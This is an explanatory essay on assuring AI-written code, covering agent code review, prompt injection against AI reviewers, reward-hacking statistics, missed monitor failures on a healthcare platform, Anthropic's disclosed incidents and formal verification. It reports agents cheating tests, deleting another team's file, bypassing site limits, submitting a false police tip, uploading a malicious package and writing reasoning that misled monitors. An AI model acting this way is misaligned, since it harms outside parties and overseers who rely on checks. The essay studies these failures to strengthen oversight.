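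Vendors' contracts have hardly changed either. They contain much the same disclaimers as when people wrote and reviewed the code, so the customer's legal position may not have been much better then. Still, a customer could once ask who had reviewed a program and understand roughly what the answer meant. The essay suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty based on its scenarios and scores, but insurers do not yet have a category for pricing that risk.

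### Monperrus's case for agent review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues for a milder policy than StrongDM's. Agents would approve most changes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of design and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents can serve every purpose of code review faster and more cheaply than people can.
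2. Human review of agent-written code gives no real assurance and cannot keep up.
3. For routine changes, human review now costs more than it is worth.

Monperrus takes the purposes of review from Bacchelli and Bird: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Agents can clearly enforce standards. On defects, Monperrus cites research in which AI reviewers' comments on many changes were similar in quality to those of trained people. Agents also resolve more than 80 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source projects. Neither result shows what share of defects an AI reviewer catches. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can write a fix that passes a project's tests, which is a different skill from finding a defect in somebody else's change.

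The case is weaker for the social purposes of code review. Monperrus argues that agents can spread knowledge by writing explanations on demand, but the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment received summaries of the agent's edits and still knew less about their own programs. Monperrus does not argue separately that agents can keep a team aware of changes. He accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and need a substitute, such as pair programming.

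The evidence that human review struggles to keep up is better than the evidence that people rubber-stamp agent-written code. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, waits for a reviewer grew by more than half after agents arrived, though reviewers at the typical firm also spent more time and wrote more comments. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees did describe rubber-stamping, but the broader claim relies on a paper from 2015, long before coding agents existed.

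*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that human review has recently increased in public GitHub projects. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent in early 2026, close to the share for human-written ones. However, in 40.1 per cent of the agent-written pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had asked the agent for the code. If that developer counts as the author, these changes received no independent human review.

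On cost, Monperrus says that developers spend 10 to 15 per cent of their hours on review and cites the Google study. Sadowski and colleagues' average of 3.2 hours a week is only 8 per cent of a 40-hour week. But the hours alone cannot settle whether review is worthwhile, because the answer also depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose agents have already approved a change. Let p be the chance that it still contains a fault, d the chance that a human reviewer would catch it, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of the review. Looking only at faults, human review is worth paying for when:

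p × d × L > c

With invented figures of 2 per cent for p, 30 per cent for d and $100 for c, review is worth its cost if the fault would cost more than about $17,000. This supports Monperrus's view of a small change to a web page, and also supports keeping people involved in changes to an access system. Nobody can decide which changes need review without estimates of p and d, and Monperrus offers none.

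Working programmers disagree about this too. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review, used an AI model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and then mapped 67 proposed causal relationships. The programmers generally thought that fully automated review would let teams approve more changes with less delay, but they disagreed about whether it would make code better or more secure. One source credited an AI tool with catching about 82 per cent of planted bugs, while another said that automated review catches style problems but misses faults that appear only under heavy load. Some of these opinions come from companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written others, so they are more useful for deciding what researchers should test than for judging which side is right.

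The map also includes a difficulty for Monperrus's plan. Many programmers believe people learn to review code by writing it and examining it closely. If agents take over the routine changes, the people who must approve the high-risk ones will have had less practice.

Monperrus answers five objections, though most of the answers leave something open:

| Objection | Monperrus's answer | What remains open |
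|---|---|---|
| An AI reviewer may approve faulty code without any sign of doubt | Require several agents to agree, and train them to report uncertainty | All the agents may miss the same fault |
| A model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write | Use models that specialise in security | Not all shared mistakes are about security |
| Text hidden in the code may manipulate an AI reviewer | Treat this as a major threat | Monperrus accepts that no complete defence exists |
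| People must judge whether a change fits the overall design | Use design documents and separate design reviews | Someone has to notice that a routine change affects the design |
| People must judge ethical questions and answer for harm | Consider ethics when setting requirements, and monitor the live system | A harmful change may look routine and never reach a person |

The hidden-text problem, known as prompt injection, can be as simple as a code comment instructing an AI reviewer to approve the change. It is most serious for open-source projects, which accept code from strangers. Monperrus expects these projects to benefit especially from AI review because their maintainers have little time.

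Monperrus relies on agents to send uncertain or risky changes to a person. An agent can do this when it detects its own uncertainty, but it will approve a faulty change if it is confident that the change is sound. People could estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of approved changes, which would take far less time than reviewing every change.

### How independent an AI reviewer is

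Requiring several agents to agree helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. If three AI reviewers each miss a fifth of all faults and their misses are independent, all three together miss only 0.8 per cent of faults (0.2³).

Now suppose that a tenth of faults are invisible to every reviewer, and that each reviewer independently misses a ninth of the rest. Each still misses a fifth of all faults, but the share that gets past all three is much larger:

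0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

About 10 per cent of faults now get through, almost 13 times as many as before. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the difference. Adding more reviewers of the same kind could not bring the figure below 10 per cent, but even a mediocre human reviewer could lower it by catching some faults that all the models miss.

A model's judgement of its own work is a particular concern. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research institute Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. None met it, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this bias would be a poor judge of whether its own code change needed correcting. Many respondents to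 the LeadDev survey nevertheless worked at organisations that let agents review their own code.

Epoch's result may not carry over fully to code. Its tasks included graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and a model can't run a test to find out which of two designs is better. A code reviewer also usually accepts or rejects a single change rather than choosing between two. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an AI reviewer is independent. Using another company's model as the reviewer should reduce any preference a model has for its own work, but models trained on much of the same public code may still share other mistakes.

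### What a passing test is worth

Both teams relied on automated tests, but an agent can cheat by passing a test without doing what the person wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheated in this way in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

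If these rates applied to a project of 1,500 pull requests, the agents would cheat on about 12 at the lowest rate and 942 at the highest. A passing test is therefore much better evidence from some models than from others. But Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to measure cheating, and everyday programming may offer fewer opportunities to cheat. The scenarios also cover more than tests. Faisal reports that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

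A team that relies on tests needs to know what share of its passing results come from cheating, which can be higher than the share of runs in which agents cheat. Suppose agents cheat in 8 of 100 runs and always pass when they do. If 72 of the other 92 runs pass, then 8 of the 80 passing results, or 10 per cent, come from cheating. If agents cheat just as often on a harder task but only 24 of the other runs pass, the share rises to 25 per cent, so passing results are least reliable on the tasks that agents find hardest.

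An agent's knowledge of the rules also affects whether it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Ninety-four per cent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted cheated themselves. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection, since 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. This suggests removing rejected cheats from the shared record, as well as blocking them, when a team's agents read one another's work and review comments.

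A smaller test had a different result. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, which suggests a true rate below about 1.5 per cent in that setting. Mawer thinks cheating spreads through a team's rules for accepting work rather than through the code. That would explain the difference, since Vaid's agents knew what would count as accepted. But Mawer tested only one coding agent in one repository, so differences between models could also explain it. None of the 200 runs removed the planted cheat, so it would have stayed in the program until someone looked for it.

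StrongDM's hidden scenarios make cheating harder because an agent cannot write code to fit a test it has never seen. Cheating is still possible, though, and Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting it. Efroni instead builds known shortcuts into programming tasks, so a computer can automatically detect when an agent takes one. A team could test its AI reviewers similarly, by slipping changes with known faults into the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve.

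## Monitors that missed failures in a healthcare platform and at Anthropic

Known faults can also show whether a monitor works. This matters most to people who cannot read code, because they rely on tests and monitors for anything they cannot see themselves. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes one such person, who runs a working healthcare platform but has no formal training in software engineering. Coding agents built the platform, which she could not have written alone. It handles scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice, helps with note-taking, and manages access control, backups and audits in the background.

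The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026. Where they could, they checked her account against six months of decision logs, incident records and other project files.

### What the operator kept for herself

The operator describes a feature and approves or revises the agent's plan before the agent writes any code. The agent then makes the change and runs the tests. A second agent, which has not seen the first agent's conversation, reviews the result. The change next goes to staging, a private copy of the platform where the operator can try it. It reaches the live system only if she approves it.

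She therefore delegated the programming and most of the technical review, but kept the decision to release. She also decides which lessons go into a rulebook that the main agent rereads at the start of every session. Each session otherwise starts afresh, so a bad rule could affect all later work. File permissions and the system's design keep the agents away from the practice's live records, so a careless agent can't read or delete them during development. Code that she has approved may still handle those records once it is released.

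Ferris and Bonilla conclude that she exercised control mainly at the points where an agent's output became permanent or began to affect the practice. Because there are far fewer such points than lines of code, one person could oversee a system she could not read, but each approval was only as sound as the evidence it was based on.

In staging, she could open a page, try it and judge whether it worked, but she depended on other software to check whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. The clearest failures that Ferris and Bonilla found were in these parts of the system, which she could not see.

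### Four failures in the checks

Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. In a hypothetical example, a monitor checks each night that the backup job has started and a new file has appeared. It would report success even if the file were empty, and a medical practice might discover this only after losing its records. A more direct check would restore the backup to a spare machine and compare it with the original. That takes longer, which makes the weaker check tempting.

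An audit also stopped running without producing a failure. If an alert goes off only when an audit finds a problem, nobody can tell from the lack of alerts whether all is well or the audit has stopped. One remedy is a separate timer that raises an alert if no completion message arrives by a certain hour.

Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. Suppose there are 100 checks, of which 90 report and 88 pass:

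displayed pass rate = 88/90 ≈ 98%

confirmed pass rate = 88/100 = 88%

If the ten missing checks had all passed, the true rate would be 98 per cent. But a check may fail to report because the thing it examines is broken, so there could well be faults behind the missing results. The displayed rate can even improve as the system gets worse. If the two failing checks also stopped reporting, the dashboard would show 88 passes out of 88, or 100 per cent. Displaying "88 passed, 2 failed, 10 missing" would solve this without any new tests.

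In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform's operations. For example, if a monitor restarted every job that ran for more than two hours, a job that needed three hours would never finish.

Automatic repair is particularly risky when real failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 jobs get stuck each week, and a monitor catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the healthy jobs, raising about 100 false alarms. The false alarms waste some time if a person reads them, but a program that acts on every alarm interrupts about 100 healthy jobs to rescue 20 stuck ones. Ferris and Bonilla therefore ask whether a check's powers are limited enough that a wrong result cannot immediately cause harm. The monitor could, for example, restart a job once and then alert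 a person.

### Testing the checks themselves

Ferris and Bonilla relate these incidents to the test-oracle problem, the difficulty of finding a reliable way to decide whether a program's output is correct. The engineer could do the sum for the online shop's gift card by hand, but no calculation can verify a summary of a patient's visit. Perhaps only someone who was in the room can tell whether it leaves out anything important. People often settle for a check that is easier to automate, but it can run exactly as written without showing what they need to know, as happened with the backups.

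The operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." As part of her workflow, she deliberately recreated a failure and confirmed that the corresponding test caught it. This is a form of fault seeding, which means planting a known fault to see whether a check detects it. To test a backup monitor, an engineer could corrupt a spare copy of a backup and wait for an alert. A monitor that looks only for a new file would not send one. Mutation testing automates fault seeding by making many small changes to a program, such as replacing "more than" with "at least", and counting how many cause a test to fail.

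Planted faults can also help a team estimate how many real ones remain. If a team plants 20 faults and its checks find 15, the checks catch about 75 per cent of faults. If they also find 30 real faults, the program probably contained about 40 (30/0.75), of which about ten remain. This assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. The estimate of remaining faults is probably too low, since people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

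Fault seeding is especially useful when an AI model writes the tests. Ferris and Bonilla cite research showing that when a model's instructions contain faulty code, it writes less accurate tests that detect fewer bugs. The model may be treating the fault as intended behaviour. A team that plants the fault already knows that the test should fail.

The researchers also compared the platform's existing checks with four outside references that nobody had consulted while developing them: two lists of common security risks in web software, a list of 25 dangerous programming weaknesses, and the relevant parts of the US rules on protecting electronic health records. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items in these references (82 per cent).

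That is a respectable result for someone without software training, but it counts the checks that exist without testing whether they work. A backup monitor could count towards the total and still miss an empty backup. An attacker might also need only one of the 15 weaknesses that no check covers. Because the references are public, the models may have learned them in training, so the score does not show that the operator's method would find unfamiliar problems.

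This is a single case with no comparison group. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the workflow reduced defects or made the platform secure, and they warn that the operator may have viewed her own system too favourably. The records contain only the failures that somebody eventually found. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code all used Anthropic's Claude models, so they may have shared blind spots. The operator had some protection against this because she could put difficult questions separately to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

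### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic has far more expertise than the healthcare operator, but it too was slow to notice what its software had done. On 18 July 2026, it had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating it might have information about one of the cases.

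The police first heard about the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The site had never forwarded it to them.

The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed that week. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

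- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool that Claude uses to open web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

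Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins its models had carried out during earlier cybersecurity tests. The police complained that Anthropic had not informed them for months, according to Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. In their statement, they said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and called on technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

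Both positions are reasonable. The tip wasted little or no detective time, but only because the website treated it as spam. If the site had forwarded it, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead before Anthropic told them where it came from.

### Searching hundreds of millions of records

Anthropic found the incidents described in its October report during a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. Anthropic began examining its past tests because OpenAI had disclosed that month that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, not because one of Anthropic's own monitors had raised an alert.

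The main evidence in such a search is the transcript of each run. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic examined first, the transcripts contained the model's written reasoning, its tool calls, and the results. A reader with the right transcript could follow what had happened step by step, but finding the right one was hard.

In September, Anthropic published details of its search for the earlier break-ins, which show the scale of the records. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company found that set in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an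 early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems.

The January transcript had therefore existed for about seven months before anyone at Anthropic knew what it contained. The first scan had the same weakness as the healthcare platform's pass rate, because it covered only the records it had received.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. Reading them at one minute each would have taken one person about 153,000 hours, or roughly 77 years of full-time work. People could not have read them all, but a Claude model may overlook some of the same things as the Claude models it is checking.

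The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding known incidents is a useful test, like finding planted faults, but four is a small number. A search that detects half of all such incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like. Smaller incidents, such as sending a form that should not have been sent, may be harder to detect.

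### Why the tip went unnoticed

Loupia (2026) writes in *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* that Anthropic spotted the false tip two months after the model sent it. That would put the discovery in mid-September, about three weeks before the company told the police. If "two months" is approximate, the delay between finding the tip and reporting it could be quite different.

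Anthropic's monitoring at the time probably explains much of the first delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) discusses the earlier break-ins rather than the tip. In it, the company acknowledges that it had watched some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is better at finding repeated behaviour than isolated events. If a company reviews a random 5 per cent of transcripts, a single bad run has a 5 per cent chance of being included. If the same behaviour occurs in 50 runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), though the reviewer still has to recognise the problem.

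The tip may have been hard to recognise because Claude's job was to perform tasks on web pages, which normally includes filling in forms. This form was a problem because it was on a real police website and Claude entered a false claim. A monitor that looks for hacking could easily miss it, just as the backup monitors missed unusable backups.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In the most serious of the earlier incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. When Anthropic later tested new monitors on the transcripts, the ones that relied on the model's reasoning missed this incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so they treated the harm as unreal. Those monitors caught the other incidents, and Anthropic reports that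 its new live monitors reliably catch all of this behaviour.

Even when a monitor flags a problem, people may not act on it. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks with automatic scoring, and some of these tasks mistakenly reward cheating. By spring 2026, it was producing practice tasks faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on every task that the monitors flagged, and problems accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

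A program at the healthcare platform acted on a false alarm, and people at Anthropic ignored some true ones. More accurate alarms would reduce both mistakes. Extra reviewers would reduce only the second, and only if they had time to investigate each warning before rejecting it.

### Blocking an action before it happens

How quickly someone must notice a problem depends on how soon it does harm. Each run in the earlier break-ins involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alert in the first hour could have let a person stop it. Submitting a form takes seconds, so the police may already have a false tip by the time an engineer reads an alert about it. Preventing that requires a check before submission.

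In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier, or automatic filter, that can act before harm occurs. It checks internal cybersecurity tests for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm usually ends one test run, so automatic action is safer here than on a live healthcare platform. But the classifier might not have stopped the tip, which involved no escape and, apparently, no internet access beyond what the task allowed.

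*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic took a broader step in October, when it cut live web access for all internal evaluations. The company plans to keep it off until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. Without web access, Claude cannot send anything to the police during a test, even if every monitor fails, but the test also reveals less about how Claude behaves on real websites. The suspension does not cover ordinary internal use, where some of the reported actions occurred.

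Clearer instructions could prevent some incidents too. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, says Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some failures by specifying the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. In August, the company had already asked outside testers to phrase such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). Claude had received a false description of that kind before the earlier break-ins. An instruction still applies if the test is misconfigured.

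People will keep giving agents vague tasks in everyday use, so Anthropic is also changing its training and using several layers of protection. Сизов reports that the company does not yet think its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, is enough when models search the web and operate a computer.

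## Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

A formal proof can rule out a whole class of failures before anyone runs the program, whereas monitors catch a failure only after something has gone wrong. Until recently, few teams had the resources to produce such a proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification startup Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for instance to compress files or display images.

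### From a specification to a checked proof

Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts a list of prices from lowest to highest. To verify it, someone must first write a specification. An obvious one is that no item in the output is larger than the item after it:

output[i] ≤ output[i + 1], for every position i except the last

A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. It would pass with a valid proof and lose every price. The specification must therefore also require the output to contain the same items as the input. If "the same items" ignores repeats, however, the function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. A precise version requires each value to appear in the output exactly as many times as in the input.

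These two conditions are enough for a list of prices. If the function sorts whole orders by price, the conditions do not specify which of two €20 orders comes first, and the shop may need the older one first. A computer cannot determine whether the omission is deliberate, so someone who knows what the function is for has to read the specification.

The next step is the proof. Suppose the function takes the items one at a time and inserts each into a growing output list, just before the first larger item. The proof shows that after k items, the output is in order and contains exactly those k items. This is true when k is zero and the list is empty. If it is true after k items, inserting the next one in the right place keeps the list in order and adds nothing else, so it is also true after k + 1. So it is true for lists of every length.

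Finally, a computer checks the proof, which people or agents write in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle. A small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, regardless of who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that if a model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

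The kernel could also contain a mistake, and a model might find and exploit it. But the kernel is short and every proof relies on the same one, so it is practical for experts to examine it very closely.

### Turning existing tests into theorems

Writing specifications for 123 libraries would have taken a lot of human work. Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of it by reusing fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. Many open-source projects already maintain fuzz harnesses, small test programs that pass these inputs to the library, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs them.

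Fuzzing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte inputs, and a fuzzer running a million a second for a century would try about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them. Instead of relying on a test not having crashed so far, the project proved that it never crashes.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Software first compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a relatively simple instruction set. It also adds checks that turn hidden memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, into crashes. Other software combines the compiled program with Theorem's mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the specification. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

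If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and starts again on a new specification for the patched program. An agent could use patches to cheat by deleting most of the library and then easily proving that what remains never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and kept a log of patches for auditing.

Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Fuzzing would probably have missed some of these bugs, including ones that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude did not succeed with every harness, and Anthropic also published specifications that Claude could not prove.

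The theorem is that for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program finishes normally, without memory errors or failed assertions. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. The table shows what this guarantee covers.

| Covered by the proofs | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| The library calls that the harness makes | Other ways of using the library |
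| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that no assertion checks |
| Single-threaded programs on a model of RISC-V and Linux | Programs that do several things at once, and other processors |
| The patched library, where Claude made a patch | The version people already have installed |

Some harnesses contain assertions about results, which the proof also covers. For example, a harness might compress a file, decompress it and check that nothing has changed. Anthropic acknowledged that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, so the programs on their computers are not the exact ones in the proofs. Many bugs in the source code would appear on any processor, so the results are still useful for x86 and ARM, but they are no longer a guarantee. Patches help users only once the projects adopt them, and finding flaws with AI has outpaced fixing them.

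### A valid proof for a faulty library

Lim and colleagues invented a small library to show how the second row of the table can matter. The library can open a stream of data, read a chunk of it and close it. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. That sequence never crashes, so the theorem is true and a proof would pass.

But the function that reads data has a bug. It limits each request to the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then requests another 40, only 24 remain, so the function also reads the 16 bytes that follow the stream in memory. Reading a stream in chunks is normal, and flaws like this can expose passwords.

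The example shows that a library can have such a bug despite a valid proof, but it doesn't show how many of the 123 libraries do. Lim and colleagues propose broader harnesses that generate every permitted sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. These theorems are harder to prove because the prover has to handle arbitrarily long sequences and any state the library keeps between calls. An agent also wrote the harnesses, inferring each library's rules from its code and documentation, and the researchers checked them by hand. If the agent had wrongly ruled out reading twice, the proof would again have missed the bug.

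### The comparison with seL4

The usual example of how much effort formal verification used to take is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system). According to Lim and colleagues, it took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C, with 200,000 lines of proof. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read the C code in about 44 hours. Twenty person-years is about 40,000 working hours, so the proof took roughly 900 times as long as one careful reading.

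The 239 proofs took a few weeks, but they establish much weaker theorems than the seL4 project's. That project proved functional correctness, meaning that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, as well as explicit security properties. Even if the sorting function were proved never to crash, it could still return prices in the wrong order or return none. The few weeks also don't include earlier work on the test harnesses, and Anthropic's announcement lists 15 authors.

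*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) provides a closer comparison. The two MIT researchers used Claude to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The verification took 102 days, including building the proof framework. Even if both worked on it full time, that is about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. Zeldovich also worked on the Anthropic and Theorem project.

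| | seL4 | xv6 | 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Full behaviour against a specification, and security properties | The kernel's internal rules, and the output of certain commands | No crashes in 239 test programs |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million | Typically about 600,000 per program |
| Time | 20 person-years | 102 days | A few weeks |

The xv6 proof is stronger in some respects than older work on kernels, because it covers sudden power cuts and several processor cores running at once. But it does not show that one program cannot learn another's data, or that every program eventually makes progress. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also did much of the intellectual work themselves. They planned the approach in detail, helped design the intermediate specifications, and wrote instructions to the agents that were about three times as long as their paper, though they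 did not have to inspect the 1.6 million lines of proof.

One of their main theorems is that if someone types "echo hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A computer that never printed anything would also satisfy this, just as an empty list satisfies "the output is sorted". The researchers ruled out this trivial case with one ordinary test, in which they ran xv6, typed the command and saw the words appear.

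### What people read instead of the code

At 200 lines an hour, reading a typical 600,000-line proof from the library project would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. At that size, all 239 proofs would total roughly 143 million lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project's total at a billion lines, which may include discarded drafts or a few enormous proofs. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because the kernel checks them.

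People read the specification and the assumptions behind it instead. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google and Google DeepMind used agents to prove security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal, including that stealing a device's current keys does not reveal its past messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. Reading those 26,000 lines would take about 130 hours, longer than it would take to read some libraries in full.

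The saving grows when many proofs share the same assumptions. Suppose it takes 100 hours to check a model of a processor and two hours to check the specification of each program. For n programs, the average is:

hours per program = 100/n + 2

One program takes 102 hours, but 239 programs take about 2.4 hours each, regardless of code length. Reading each program would take 50 hours if it had 10,000 lines. With these invented figures, formal proof multiplies inspection capacity by about 20. The gain applies only to the properties in the specification. A person reading the code might also notice a wrong result or a confusing design.

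Projects that share a model also share its mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard mathematical model of the RISC-V processor, which many other projects use. Real hardware can also differ from a model in ways that nobody suspects. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, noted in a mailing-list message that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws disclosed in 2018, because the processors did things that the models left out.

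*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof for a complete program on an x86 processor, where the standard libraries are much more complicated than in the RISC-V project. The theorem assumes one specific processor and a few favourable responses from the operating system, and it allows the program to crash during startup, before it reaches its main part. Leip states these conditions openly, but a customer who hears only that the program is "formally verified" would probably not expect them.

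People can also lose track of which program a proof is about. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate one of the company's software packages into Lean, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. They consider this an excellent way to find faults, but not evidence that the package is correct, because the proofs are about a model of the code that may differ from the original. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this risk by proving theorems about the compiled program itself, as did the Signal team.

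Other teams divide the work between people and agents in the same way. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes how agents proved 22 theorems about part of a widely used compression library over 1,595 sessions. People kept the final say over the models and specifications. An agent that could change the specification could make its job easy, much as StrongDM's agents could by rewriting their tests.

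### How programmers came to trust compilers

Programmers have given up reading code once before, when growing programs made it impractical to check a compiler's output line by line. Compilers first appeared in the 1950s, when programmers were used to writing machine instructions by hand. Ferris and Bonilla list what gradually replaced line-by-line checking.

Test suites were the first method used to check compilers on a large scale. In 1973, the US National Bureau of Standards published a set of Fortran programs for checking whether a compiler followed the language's rules. In the 1990s, researchers developed translation validation, in which a separate program checks after each compilation that the machine instructions do the same thing as the original code. Researchers then built verified compilers such as CompCert, a realistic C compiler with a proof that its translations preserve the program's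 meaning. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale verification. Researchers also found many bugs by running random programs through several compilers and looking for disagreements.

Compilers had a big advantage over coding agents, however. A compiler's input is a program with a precise meaning, so its translation is either right or wrong. The shop's engineer asked an agent to stop order totals from falling below zero without specifying what should happen to the gift card.

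Ferris and Bonilla point out other differences between agents and compilers. Agents work on systems that change during the work, and may edit the tests meant to check them. A compiler also usually treats the same code the same way every time, so years of successful use are good evidence about the next compilation, whereas an agent may handle the same request differently the next time.

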